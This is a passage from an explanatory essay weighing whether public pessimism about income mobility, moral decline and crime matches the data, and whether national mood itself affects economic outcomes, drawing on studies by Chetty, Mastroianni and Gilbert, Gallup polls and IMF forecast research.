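The pessimists have a better case on absolute mobility. Corinth and Larrimore cite Chetty and colleagues (2017), who combined surveys with tax records and found that 92% of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents had, but only 50% of those born in 1984 did. The 1994 poll question was about "most" children, and on this measure the 1984 group split almost exactly in half.

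### How both findings can be true

A generation's median income can rise by 20% even if half its members earn less than their parents did. Suppose a country has four families, with annual incomes in thousands of dollars after inflation:

| Family | Parents | Child as an adult | Did the child earn more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | Yes |
| B | 45 | 100 | Yes |
| C | 55 | 35 | No |
| D | 90 | 70 | No |
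| Median | 50 | 60 | 2 of 4 |

The median rises 20%, from 50 to 60, but absolute mobility is 50%. The children of C and D earned less than their parents because they moved down the income ranking. If the same four adult incomes had gone to the children in the order of their parents' incomes, A's child would have earned 35, B's 50, C's 70 and D's 100. All four would then have earned more than their parents, and the median would still have been 60.

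Faster growth can make up for moving down the ranking. If every child's income in the table were twice as high, C's child would earn 70 and D's child 140, and absolute mobility would be 100%. This helps explain the high figure for Americans born in 1940, whose incomes grew so quickly that most who slipped down the ranking still earned more than their parents.

Rising inequality also matters, because growth that goes mainly to the highest earners lifts few people above their parents' incomes. Chetty and colleagues estimated that if the growth of recent decades had been shared as it was for the 1940 cohort, 80% of children born in the 1980s would have had higher incomes than their parents, instead of 50%. Faster growth with the recent distribution would have raised the share only to 62%.

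The two studies also measure different things. Chetty and colleagues looked at income before tax at about age 30, while Corinth and Larrimore looked at the late thirties and counted taxes and benefits. Millennials' own incomes began to exceed Generation X's only at around 30, so the earlier study may have measured them too early. The median comparison also includes members of the older generation who had no children. Parents in their late thirties earn more on average than people without children, so their incomes are harder to exceed.

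The pessimists were wrong if they meant that the typical adult would be poorer, but right if they meant that children could no longer count on doing better than their parents. The chance of doing better has fallen very sharply since the 1940 cohort.

Millennials' accounts are also mixed. In a 2023 Federal Reserve survey, 49% said they were financially better off than their parents at the same age and a little over a fifth said they were doing about the same, so at most about 30% thought they were worse off. Among Baby Boomers, 56% said they were better off. This gap between the generations is much smaller than the fall in absolute mobility would suggest, perhaps because people know only roughly what their parents earned.

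### Housing, hours and wealth

The most common objection to the income figures is that houses have become too expensive. People aged 35 to 44 spent about 20% of their budgets on shelter and utilities in the mid-1970s and more than 25% from the mid-1990s. Corinth and Larrimore reply that food became cheaper over the same period. Shelter, utilities and food together took 40% of this age group's spending in 1972 and 39% in 2022. The price index they use includes housing, so a 20% rise in real income already accounts for higher rents.

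This is a good answer for the average household but a weaker one for people who want to buy a home in an expensive city. Home ownership among 35- to 44-year-olds fell from 66% in 1989 to 61% in 2022. Someone who predicted in 1994 that fewer children of that time would grow up to own a home would have been right.

Another objection, that families earn more only because they work more, is partly true of the Baby Boomers but not of Millennials. Boomer women did 44% more paid work in their late thirties than women of the previous generation, and longer hours account for 42% of the rise in Boomers' earnings and other private income. The extra work left less time for leisure and unpaid work at home. Millennials averaged 1,658 hours of paid work a year, almost the same as Generation X and slightly fewer than the Boomers' 1,692. Their gains came from higher pay per hour.

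Millennials aged 36 to 40 had an average net worth about $95,000 higher than Generation X at that age, and $30,000 of that difference was home equity. A small number of very rich people can raise an average a lot, so the median would better show whether the typical Millennial is wealthier. Share ownership has become more common, though, rising from 39% of 35- to 44-year-olds in 1989 to 64% in 2022.

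After grants and tax benefits, four years of college also cost a typical Millennial about $12,400 more than a member of Generation X. Millennials with a bachelor's degree earned about $5,000 a year more in their late thirties, which would cover the difference in less than three years. But loan repayments come early in a career, before the higher income.

Younger adults have another reason to feel stuck. Much of the gain in household income for Millennials in their twenties came from living with their parents. The share who depended on their parents fell below 10% by age 26 among Boomers, but not until age 31 among Millennials. A 27-year-old living with well-off parents may have a high household income but feel little sense of progress.

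Fisher and Johnson (2022), however, followed families in a different survey and found that Americans born between 1975 and 1984 had lower incomes in their mid-thirties than those born in the decade before. Corinth and Larrimore attribute part of the difference to their broader measure of income, more recent data and different price index. Those choices are reasonable, but the disagreement shows that the recent gains are small enough to depend on the method. The gain over the Boomers is harder to attribute to such choices.

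### Absolute mobility in other countries

Berman (2022), in *The Long-Run Evolution of Absolute Intergenerational Mobility*, found that absolute mobility, a child's chance of out-earning his or her parents, fell during the second half of the twentieth century in all ten advanced economies studied. Slower growth was the main cause in most of them, and rising inequality contributed. Pessimists in the United States and other rich countries are therefore reacting to a real decline.

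But absolute mobility varies a great deal between countries. Manduca, Hell and colleagues (2020), in *Trends in Absolute Income Mobility in North America and Europe*, compared people born between 1960 and 1987 in eight countries. For recent cohorts, absolute mobility was close to 50% in the United States and Canada but above 70% in Norway and Finland. They attribute most of these differences to inequality within each generation. This is compatible with Berman's result, because slower growth can reduce mobility in every country while inequality determines where it falls most.

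Americans and Canadians are among the gloomiest people in Pew's survey, which fits their low mobility. The 2024 survey did not include Norway or Finland, so it can't show whether people there are more hopeful.

### Did the gloomier countries grow more slowly?

Pew's earliest large surveys are too recent to check against the next generation's incomes, but a decade of growth offers a partial test. If a country's output per person stagnates for ten years, its children are less likely to become richer than their parents. The table compares pessimism in 2013 with growth in output per person before and after that year, using World Bank figures rounded to the nearest 5%.

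| | Worse off, 2013 | Growth, 2007–2012 | Growth, 2013–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Japan | 76% | 0% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 74% | −5% | 10% |
| Greece | 67% | −25% | 20% |
| United States | 62% | 0% | 20% |
| Poland | 61% | 20% | 45% |
| India | 23% | 25% | 60% |
| Brazil | 18% | 15% | 0% |
| Nigeria | 18% | 20% | −5% |
| Chile | 13% | 15% | 10% |

The French were right to expect slow growth, and Indians were right to be hopeful. But Brazilians and Nigerians were among the most optimistic people in the survey, and their economies stagnated over the next decade. Across the 26 countries in the 2024 survey with comparable answers from 2013 or the following winter, pessimism had almost no correlation with later growth (about −0.1).

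Pessimism was much more closely related to growth over the five years before the survey, with a correlation of about −0.7. Pew Research Center (2013) likewise noted that people's attitudes reflected their economic reality. Median growth in 2012 was 1.4% in the advanced economies it surveyed and 3.9% in the emerging ones.

The two periods of growth are themselves correlated, at about 0.35, so a fair test has to allow for earlier growth. A partial correlation does this:

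(−0.1 + 0.7 × 0.35) ÷ √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.35²)) ≈ 0.2

On this test, gloomier countries grew slightly faster, if anything. With only 26 countries, a correlation of 0.2 could easily be due to chance, and the growth figures are approximate. Still, there is no sign that people knew anything about their country's next decade beyond what its recent growth already showed.

The 26 countries do not include China, where 85% of people surveyed in 2014 expected children to be better off, according to CNN Money's *America more pessimistic than poor nations* (2014). China then grew very quickly, and including it would strengthen the simple correlation to about −0.3. But China had also been growing faster than any of the others before the survey, so forecasters would again have learned little from this optimism.

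In Poland, for example, the public mood followed economic growth. In 2013 most Poles thought their children would be worse off, although the economy had grown through the financial crisis and would grow by almost half over the next decade. They became optimistic only after several more years of rising incomes.

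## Beliefs that morals and public safety are getting worse

Economic pessimists are usually reacting to something real, such as a recession or several years of slow growth, but complaints about morals are harder to trace to events. The historian Livy wrote more than 2,000 years ago that Roman morals had collapsed, and people have made much the same complaint ever since. There is no agreed measure of kindness or honesty to test that complaint against, but crime, which many people take as a sign of the same decline, is easier to count.

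### Seventy years of the same answer

*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) compiles 177 questions that pollsters asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morals had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said morals had declined, and the proportion who said so did not change significantly over the 70 years. The paper also covers 58 such questions from 59 other countries, and most respondents saw a decline on 86% of them.

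Because the answer hardly changes, its likelihood ratio is about 1, and it can't show when morals are really getting worse.

The respondents' answers reflected more than general gloom. In some of the polls, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same about people with disabilities and gay people. Respondents also reported more decline over longer periods, as would be expected if they believed the decline was continuous.

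In 2020, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a seven-point scale. In the first of three studies, 698 participants gave an average rating of 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. The second, smaller study found that participants perceived a decline over as little as four years. In the third, the average fell from 5.20 for the year participants were born to 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020.

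Conservatives saw more decline than liberals in two of the three studies, but liberals saw it too. Older people reported a larger total decline than younger people only because they were looking back over more years. People of all ages reported about the same decline per year.

A society can become less kind because individuals become less kind as they age, or because less kind people replace those who die. Another 319 participants rated both kinds of change between 2005 and 2020. Both ratings helped to explain how much overall decline participants saw, but beliefs about individuals mattered more. Each extra point of perceived decline within individuals was associated with half a point more perceived overall decline, compared with 0.17 points for decline between generations.

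### Has everyday behaviour got worse?

Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at 107 questions about the present that pollsters had repeated over at least ten years. Almost 4.5 million Americans answered them between 1965 and 2020. Some were about general opinions, such as whether people mostly try to be helpful. Others were about specific events, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue or been mugged in the past year. If morals had been declining steadily, the answers should have got worse. But on average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers, and less than 0.2% in samples from other countries.

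However, people's standards may have changed along with their behaviour. If everyone became ruder, people might expect less and still say that others treated them with respect. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of their questions concern specific acts. This answers the objection well for questions about muggings and queues, but less well for questions about respect.

The percentages also make change look smaller than it is, because individuals differ from each other much more than one year differs from the next. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the share of people who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. If the fall was steady, the year explains only about

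(0.12² ÷ 12) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.005, or 0.5%

of the variation in the answers. The first bracket is the variance produced by a steady fall of 12 percentage points, and the second is the variance of individual answers when about 40% of people say yes. A change that cost the country a quarter of its trusting people would therefore look negligible on this measure.

Mastroianni and Gilbert also ran a Bayesian test in which any effect smaller than 0.1 standard deviations counts as negligible. Their model's predictor is the calendar year, so the threshold seems to apply to the change in a single year. Trust fell by an average of only about 0.005 standard deviations a year, so that fall would probably have counted as negligible too.

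The repeated surveys are still strong evidence against a decline as fast as the one people describe, though they don't rule out a slow one. Participants in the 2020 study perceived a fall of about 0.7 standard deviations over 20 years. A real fall at that rate would explain about 4% of the variation over 20 years, and much more over 50.

Experiments avoid the problem of changing standards because they record what people do. In a social dilemma game, each player earns more by being selfish, but the group earns more if everyone cooperates. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of such games from 1956 to 2017. According to Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*, the paper used 511 experiments and found that the cooperation rate rose from 0.38 to 0.46 after adjusting for other variables.

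Most of the players were college students in laboratories, so the games are weak evidence of how the elderly treat their neighbours or how companies treat customers. But cooperation in the games rose, while most people Mastroianni and Gilbert asked thought it had declined. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, found a similar rise in 254 Chinese studies from 1999 to 2019. It was larger than the American rise, despite the shorter period.

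These findings apply only to kindness, honesty and similar qualities. Mastroianni and Gilbert left out matters where people disagree about what is moral, such as going to church. Gallup found that membership of a church, synagogue or mosque fell from 70% of American adults in 1999 to 47% in 2020. People who consider religious observance part of morality are right that this part has declined.

### How bad news and fading memories could create the illusion

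Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two familiar biases combine to produce the illusion of moral decline. People hear more about strangers' bad behaviour than their good behaviour, partly because the news concentrates on the bad. American newspapers have also become gloomier since the 1970s, which would strengthen this effect. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones or lose more of their emotional force. The present therefore seems worse than the past, even if nothing has changed.

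A simple version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that someone's impression of people is the number of good acts they hear about, G, minus the number of bad acts, B. Years later, 80% of the good acts still count in memory but only 50% of the bad ones. If behaviour stays exactly the same, the apparent change is

(G − B) − (0.8G − 0.5B) = 0.2G − 0.5B

| | Good acts | Bad acts | Impression now | Memory of an identical past | Apparent change |
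|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in general | 40 | 60 | −20 | +2 | −22 |
| People one knows | 80 | 20 | +60 | +54 | +6 |

Two predictions follow from this mechanism. First, the illusion of decline should shrink, disappear or reverse for people one knows well, because most of what one hears about them is good, so the same memory process produces a large perceived decline among strangers and a slight perceived improvement among friends. Second, people should not perceive a decline before they were born, because they have no memories of that time to fade.

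To test the first prediction, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 283 people to compare 2005 with 2020. On average, participants thought that people in general had become worse by 0.36 points, but that individuals they had known the whole time had improved by 0.23 points. They rated the younger people who had entered their lives as worse than the older people who had left, though the gap was about half as large as for the public at large.

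This result is less secure than the others. Mastroianni and Gilbert excluded more than 40% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. With those people included, the improvement among acquaintances was statistically significant, but the overall decline no longer was. People may also think well of their friends out of loyalty, or because they stop seeing friends who behave badly.

The test of the second prediction, Study 5b, had 387 participants. Their average ratings were:

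| Time | Rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| 20 years after birth | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

People apparently think that morals were stable before they were born and have declined since. The participants were born in different decades, so they cannot all be right. A 60-year-old perceives a decline between 1961 and 2001, while a 20-year-old thinks that little changed in those years.

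This is the best evidence that the perception depends on the observer, but it is weaker evidence for the particular mechanism. People who know nothing about the 1930s or 1950s might give both the same rating, whatever causes them to see a decline in later years. Most of the perceived decline comes after the age of 20, which fits an explanation based on memory but also the idea that adults notice more bad behaviour than children do. Mastroianni and Gilbert accept that the illusion probably has several causes and say only that theirs is a plausible one.

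### Perceived and recorded crime in the United States

The United States measures crime in two main ways. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) compiles police records, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics asks a large sample of people whether they have been victims. The survey matters because people report fewer than seven in ten violent crimes to the police, according to *Perception and Reality*, a study of public concern about crime (Lopez and Graham, 2026).

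Both measures of violent crime show a long fall. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Violent and Property Crime Rates Declined in 2009* reports that violent crimes fell from 51.2 per 1,000 people in 1994 to 17.1 in 2009. Police recorded 758 violent crimes per 100,000 people in 1991 and 328 in 2025. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that the murder rate in 2025 equalled the lowest since national estimates began in 1936.

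Gallup has asked Americans in 33 different years since 1989 whether there is more crime in the country than a year ago. In 29 of those years, most people said there was more. The share who said so peaked at 89% in 1992 and fell to 41% in 2001, but from 2005 to 2023 it was never below 60%. In most years, Gallup has also asked about crime in the respondent's own area.

The table below compares the answers with FBI crime rates. It leaves out 2021, when many police forces did not supply usable data, and compares 2022 with 2020 instead. The 1992 survey ended on 1 March, so its answers are treated as judgements about 1991. For the national answers, 2026 counts as a year of falling crime because violent crime dropped by 10.6% in the first half of the year.

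| Question and outcome | Crime rose: years in which most people said "more" | Crime fell: years in which most people said "more" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country, all recorded crime | 4 of 5 | 24 of 27 | 0.9 |
| Whole country, violent crime only | 9 of 9 | 19 of 23 | 1.2 |
| Own area, all recorded crime | 4 of 5 | 4 of 25 | 5 |
| Own area, violent crime only | 5 of 9 | 3 of 21 | 4 |

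For all recorded crime, the national majority was right in only 7 of the 32 years. These were four years when crime rose and a majority said "more", and three when crime fell and no majority said "more". The answers didn't help show whether crime was rising, since people were about as likely to report a rise when it was falling. They did better on violent crime, with 13 correct years, but mainly because they nearly always said "more".

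People's answers about their own areas seem to have been much more informative than their answers about the country. However, the local likelihood ratios rest on only a few years of rising crime, and some of the majorities were as small as 51%. The country consists of local areas, so the two sets of answers should roughly agree, but the national figure was higher every time, by about 20 percentage points on average.

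People make the same distinction when they judge how bad crime is. In 2023, 63% told Gallup that crime was an extremely or very serious problem in the United States, and 17% said so about their own area. The research organisation NORC surveyed 113,000 people around the November 2026 midterm elections. Very few thought crime was a major problem in their own community, but most thought it was one in big cities (Asher 2026, *What Midterm Voters Said About Crime*).

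Pessimism about public safety in the early 2020s has more support in victim surveys than in police records. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimates from its victim survey that Americans suffered 6.7 million violent crimes in 2024, up from 4.6 million in 2020, whereas the FBI's violent crime rate fell by 7% over the same period. Part of the difference may come from simple assault, which the victim survey normally counts and the FBI's rate does not. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2026) therefore excludes simple assault when comparing the two measures.

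In 2000, 14% of Gallup's respondents said that someone had stolen money or property from their household in the past year, and in 2023 16% did, although police records show property crime falling by almost half over that period. Gallup's samples are small, and respondents may count minor thefts that they would never report to the police. But if these answers are accurate, people had less reason to notice an improvement than police records suggest, though still little reason to say almost every year that crime was rising.

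### Murder, theft and the president's party

Lopez and Graham find that public concern follows murder more closely than it follows crime in general. From 2007 to 2025, the correlation between the annual change in the murder rate and the share of people who said national crime was up was about 0.6. But this depends on two years: 2020, when murder rose by almost a third, and 2025, when it fell by almost a fifth. Without them, the correlation is about 0.1.

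Local property crime may affect people's beliefs about crime more than local violent crime does. Lopez and Graham combined the answers of about 7,500 people from 2009 to 2021 with crime rates in their counties. People in counties with higher property crime were more likely to say that crime was up, both locally and nationally, while violent crime made no significant difference after accounting for other factors. This makes sense, because property crime was about seven times as common as violent crime. Property crime also fell in 2020, which may explain why fewer people reported a local rise in crime that year than in 2019, even though murders had risen sharply.

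People's odds of saying that local crime was up rose 56% with each additional type of crime their household had suffered, and their odds of saying the same of national crime rose about 30%. People who thought it was a good time to find a job had 30% lower odds of saying that national crime was up, so some answers about crime probably reflect general anxiety.

The most obvious bias is political. In 27 of the 32 years compared in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (Asher, 2026), supporters of the president's party were less likely than their opponents to say that crime was rising. Crime was falling in both 2024 and 2026. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said it had risen. By November 2026, under a Republican president, 35% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats said so.

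Lopez and Graham nevertheless find no significant effect of party once they account for other factors. The two results are compatible because a Republican who is gloomy under Barack Obama and cheerful under Donald Trump will look average over the whole period. Approval of the president captures this change. People who approved of the president had 55% lower odds of saying that national crime was up.

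Overall, 46% said in November 2026 that crime had risen nationally, down from 64% two years earlier. Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) shows that the share who said crime had risen in their area had already fallen from 49% to 30% in one year. If Republicans and Democrats each make up about three-tenths of Gallup's sample, changes in their answers account for about 12 of the 18 points in the national decline. The share of independents who said crime had risen must then have fallen by about 16 points, so party loyalty probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

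Saad (2026), in *Washington, D.C., New York Reach New Highs in Perceived Safety*, reports that more Americans consider those two cities safe than at any time since 1990, while the perceived safety of Minneapolis and Seattle has fallen to record lows. Asher points out that five of the six cities rated least safe in the poll are on course for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years. Most respondents don't live in any of these cities, so they have to rely on what they hear.

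### England and Wales

The British public has made the same mistake about national crime. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which also interviews victims, the estimated number of crimes fell from about 19 million in 1995 to a little over 7 million in the year to March 2014. About six in ten adults surveyed that year thought crime had gone up across the country over the past few years, but only about a third thought it had gone up where they lived.

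A likely reason for the gap between local and national perceptions is that people in both Britain and the United States know their own streets from experience and the rest of the country from the news. American politics can't be the main reason, because Britain has the gap too, with different police forces, newspapers and political parties.

### When the decline was real

Americans who worried about rising crime in the late 1960s and 1970s were right, as the recorded rate of violent crime more than doubled between 1965 and 1975. According to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward crime rate in own area and uneasiness on the streets*, the share who said crime was increasing in their own area rose from 46% in 1967 to 62% in 1970 and 70% in 1975. Very few said it was decreasing. On a similar Gallup question, the share who said it was increasing was usually below 50%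 while crime fell from the mid-1990s to 2020.

People are more likely to be right about decline when they can see the change themselves, as with crime in their own area or empty seats in church, or when the change is very large, as with murder in 2020. They are also more likely to be right if their answers change with events. They are more likely to be wrong when they compare strangers across a whole country with strangers years ago.

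Beliefs about declining trust between people are harder to judge. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of Americans thought that their trust in each other was shrinking. They were right over the long run, since the General Social Survey shows trust falling by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2018. But most of that fall had happened by the mid-2000s, so anyone who thought trust was still falling quickly was out of date.

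The fall in trust also doesn't prove that people became less trustworthy. In the experiments Yuan and colleagues collected, Americans became more cooperative over the same decades in which they came to expect less cooperation from others. The illusion of moral decline may itself have made people less willing to trust. If so, people were right that trust was falling, although they were mistaken in thinking that others had become less moral.

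## When mood changes the outcome

Hit rates and false alarm rates measure foresight only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about an economy or a country can change the outcome by changing what people do. The forecaster's record then reflects both what the forecaster knew and how other people reacted.

A forecaster's track record can be misleading when the forecasts change what happens, as two hypothetical forecasters show. The first knows nothing and predicts a recession in 20 years picked at random out of 100. His gloom frightens people into saving, which raises the chance of a recession in those years from 15% to 30%, so about six of his predictions come true. The second predicts a disaster in 20 of 100 years and would be right every time if nobody listened. But people listen and prevent nine out of ten of the disasters, so only two of the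 predictions come true.

| | Warnings | Bad outcomes after a warning | Years without a warning | Bad outcomes without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, but frightens people | 20 | 6 | 80 | 12 |
| Knows everything, and people act | 20 | 2 | 80 | 0 |

The ignorant forecaster has a hit rate of 33% (6 of 18) and a false alarm rate of 17% (14 of 82). His likelihood ratio is therefore about 2, slightly better than the roughly 1.7 for American households' 10-point rule. Of his 20 warnings, 6 come true (30%), which is three times the rate for the forecaster who was always right.

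To judge whether mood changed an outcome, researchers would have to know what would have happened if nobody had reacted. They therefore look for changes in mood that the economy did not cause, and for places where people ignored warnings of decline.

### Bad news from outside the economy

Sentiment usually falls for a reason, such as rising unemployment, and that reason may reduce spending by itself. Lagerborg, Pappa and Ravn (2021), in *Sentimental Business Cycles*, get around this by using mass shootings in the United States. News of a shooting upsets people across the country, but the shooting itself has almost no direct effect on national output. They count deaths in public shootings that killed at least seven people, and proceed in three steps:

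1. A statistical model predicts each month's Michigan Expectations Index, unemployment, industrial production, prices, interest rates, share prices and economic uncertainty from the previous 18 months. The part it fails to predict is that month's surprise.
2. They measure how far surprises in expectations, and in each of the other variables, move with deaths in shootings.
3. The ratio of the two gives the immediate effect of sentiment, and the model then traces it forward.

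For unemployment, for example,

effect of sentiment = covariance(deaths, surprise in unemployment) ÷ covariance(deaths, surprise in expectations)

Between 1965 and August 2007, a fall in sentiment of this kind depressed expectations for about 13 months. Industrial production reached its lowest point after about seven months, and unemployment peaked after 13 to 16 months. Spending on non-durable goods stayed low for almost two years, while spending on durable goods fell further but recovered sooner. Lagerborg and colleagues estimate that such shifts in mood account for 20% to 25% of the unpredictable variation in industrial production six to twelve months ahead, and about 20% of that in unemployment.

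That would make mood a major cause of recessions, but 21 shootings are limited evidence for such a large claim. Some of the checks are reassuring. For example, the effects disappeared when the economists randomly shuffled the deaths between months. But when they extended the data to 2018, the link between shootings and sentiment became too weak to rely on, probably because shootings had become so frequent. The method also assumes that shootings affect the economy only through sentiment. That would be wrong if people avoided shopping centres for fear of being shot, even if they felt no gloomier about the economy.

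### Elections and the losing side

A presidential election cheers up the winner's supporters and depresses the loser's, although both groups live in the same economy. Economists have used this difference to study the effects of mood, with conflicting results.

Benhabib and Shapiro (2018), in *How Persistent Are the Effects of Sentiment Shocks?*, report that optimism had large effects on economic growth in American states between 2005 and 2016. They estimate how much of each state's optimism about the national economy came from politics, using the share of its members of Congress who belonged to the president's party. A one-standard-deviation rise in this politically driven optimism added 2.5 percentage points to the state's output growth in the first year and an average of 1.0 points a year over three years. It added 1.3 points to consumption growth in the first year and 0.58 points a year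 over five.

These effects are suspiciously large, since 2.5 points is most of the ordinary variation in state growth rates. The president's allies in Congress might also bring federal money to their states, which would raise growth regardless of mood.

*Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, 2023) found large partisan shifts in expectations after the 2008 and 2016 elections but no effect on household spending. The spending data come from administrative records, so they don't depend on what people say they will buy. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Government Economic Policy, Sentiments, and Consumption*, compared counties that leaned towards the losing party with others. It estimated a very small effect on spending, precisely enough to rule out a large one. For instance, pessimism about government policy during the Great Recession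 can't have reduced consumption as much as the collapse in house prices did.

A possible reason is that a change of president barely affects what people expect for themselves. Wang, Koh and Monninger examined 12 presidential elections since 1980 in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026). Expectations for the national economy reversed sharply when the White House changed hands, but expectations about personal finances and job loss hardly moved. Few respondents had stated their party, so the economists inferred it from age, education, income and similar details. When they checked this method, it was right only 57% of the time. Such errors would hide partisan differences, but they should do so for both kinds of question, so the contrast is still informative.

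This explanation does not fit the mass shootings, which had their clearest effect on answers about the country's next twelve months but still seem to have reduced spending. Partisan gloom may be less sincere than gloom after a shooting. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which partisans disagreed less about economic facts when researchers paid them for correct answers, so some partisans seem to be expressing support for their side more than reporting a belief. If they don't really expect a recession, they have no reason to put off buying a car.

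### Seventeen rich countries

The effects of mood also seem to vary by country. In *Sentiment, productivity, and economic growth*, Constantinides, Montone and colleagues (2025) took consumer confidence surveys from 17 countries between 1975 and 2019, removed the part of confidence that economic data could explain, and tested whether the rest predicted growth. The table shows the change in annual growth, in percentage points, after a one-standard-deviation rise in unexplained confidence. A dash marks an estimate that was not statistically significant, and an asterisk marks one that was only marginally significant.

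| | Six G7 countries: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Eleven smaller countries: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 0.57 | 0.23* | – | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Employment | 0.28 | – | – | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| GDP | 0.27 | – | −0.23* | 0.78 | 0.37 | – |
| Productivity | – | – | – | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

In the large economies, GDP rose only slightly, and the gain had almost disappeared by the third year. In the smaller ones, GDP ended up more than 1% higher. Constantinides and colleagues think that people in smaller economies find it harder to tell a change of mood from real news. Optimism there pushes up share prices, which lets firms raise money cheaply and invest more.

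The estimates for the smaller countries do not fit together well. Output growth should roughly equal productivity growth plus two-thirds of employment growth, plus a contribution from new capital. The first-year productivity and employment estimates therefore imply a GDP gain of at least 1.11 + ⅔ × 0.88 = 1.7 points, more than double the estimated 0.78, which makes the productivity result doubtful. The employment estimates also changed between drafts. Chicago Booth's summary of the 2023 version gave first-year gains of 0.16 points for the G7 countries and 0.59 for the others.

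A more basic problem is that unexplained confidence may be well founded. Households may know about new orders or planned layoffs before these appear in any data, so their mood could predict growth without causing it. Constantinides and colleagues report similar results when they use only changes in mood related to the weather, which is better evidence that mood affects growth.

### Why didn't record gloom stop Americans spending?

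If gloom reduces spending, the fall in American sentiment should have lowered consumption growth. The Michigan index dropped by about 35 points between March 2024 and May 2026. Gallup's confidence index was also still below its level from before the war with Iran, according to Econbrowser. The Michigan survey's switch to web interviews explains perhaps 4 to 10 points of its drop. The rest is about two standard deviations, taking 13 points as one standard deviation. On the G7 estimate, a fall of that size would lower consumption growth by 2 × 0.57, or about 1.1 percentage points.

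Spending grew by 2.4% to 2.8% a year in the summer and autumn of 2026. If gloom had cut that growth by 1.1 percentage points, spending would have grown by 3.5% to 3.9% without it, well above the average in recent decades. That is possible but hard to believe. A loss of a few tenths of a point would be easy to miss, so the resilience of spending since 2022 is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

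Much of the recent gloom was about high prices or a president from the party people opposed. The strongest evidence that mood affects the economy comes from cases where sudden bad news frightened people of all parties, so it may not apply to households that have complained for years but kept spending.

### When optimism does the damage

Officials' forecasts can influence spending too. Di Bella and Grigoli studied revisions to forecasts of long-run growth in 89 countries in *Optimism, Pessimism, and Short-Term Fluctuations* (2018). When forecasters raised a country's long-run growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, higher consumption added between 0.09 and 0.16 points to its GDP growth, and investment added slightly less. The effects lasted about two years, and downward revisions reduced growth as much as upward revisions raised it. Forecasters may have been responding to news that households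 already had, so the revisions may not have caused all of these effects.

A boost of this kind can do harm if the expected growth never arrives. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) tested this with forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Recessions would follow overly high forecasts even if optimism did no harm, because a recession makes the earlier forecast too high. The test therefore needed a source of optimism unrelated to the country's prospects.

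Beaudry and Willems measured optimism by comparing the forecasting errors of IMF mission chiefs across countries. A mission chief leads the IMF's team for a country and has a large say in its growth forecast. Some chiefs are habitually more optimistic than others, and the IMF regularly moves them between countries. Beaudry and Willems identified 705 chiefs since 1990, of whom 475 had led teams for more than one country. If a chief had worked on Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, they judged his optimism about Rwanda only by his errors on Albania and Thailand, so that Rwanda's own history could not affect the measure. This method assumes that the IMF doesn't send its optimists to countries that are heading for trouble, which seems reasonable because it would have to know in advance which countries those were.

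Overestimating a country's average growth by one percentage point raised the chance of a recession three years later by about 8 points, from a base rate of 25%. Growth in that third year was 1.1 to 1.7 points lower, depending on the version of the test. A single chief's temperament had a much smaller effect. A chief who was one standard deviation more optimistic than average in other countries raised the forecast error by only about a quarter of a point, which implies roughly 2 extra points of recession risk.

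After a more optimistic forecast, growth was faster for two years and slower from the fourth year onwards. Debt appears to link the optimism to the later slowdown. Private borrowing rose quickly, and government debt grew faster from the second year. Investment fell as a share of GDP, so people seem to have borrowed mainly to consume. When the expected income did not arrive, the debts remained, and fiscal crises and requests for IMF help became more likely.

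Beaudry and Willems found no such effect in advanced economies, where the IMF is only one forecaster among many. So their result doesn't establish whether cheerful American households cause recessions, but it shows how misplaced optimism can be self-defeating. Beaudry and Willems suggest that caution can also change the outcome, for the better. Chile had based its budgets on a conservative estimate of the copper price, so its government could afford to spend more when the financial crisis came.

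### Huntington's claim that alarm brings renewal

As it stands, nothing could count against Huntington's claim that fear of decline prompts Americans to prevent it. A defender could say that the alarm worked if the country prospers and that it was justified if the country declines. Testing the claim would mean checking whether alarm led to action, whether the action made a difference, and whether alarmed countries did better than calm ones with similar problems.

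There is good evidence that alarm led to action after Sputnik. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and begun paying for science and language teaching on a new scale. It is less clear whether this renewed the economy. In *Moonshot*, the economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley used the rivalry with the Soviet Union to isolate the effects of NASA's research spending. They found that the spending increased manufacturing in space-related industries, but by about as much as other kinds of government spending would have.

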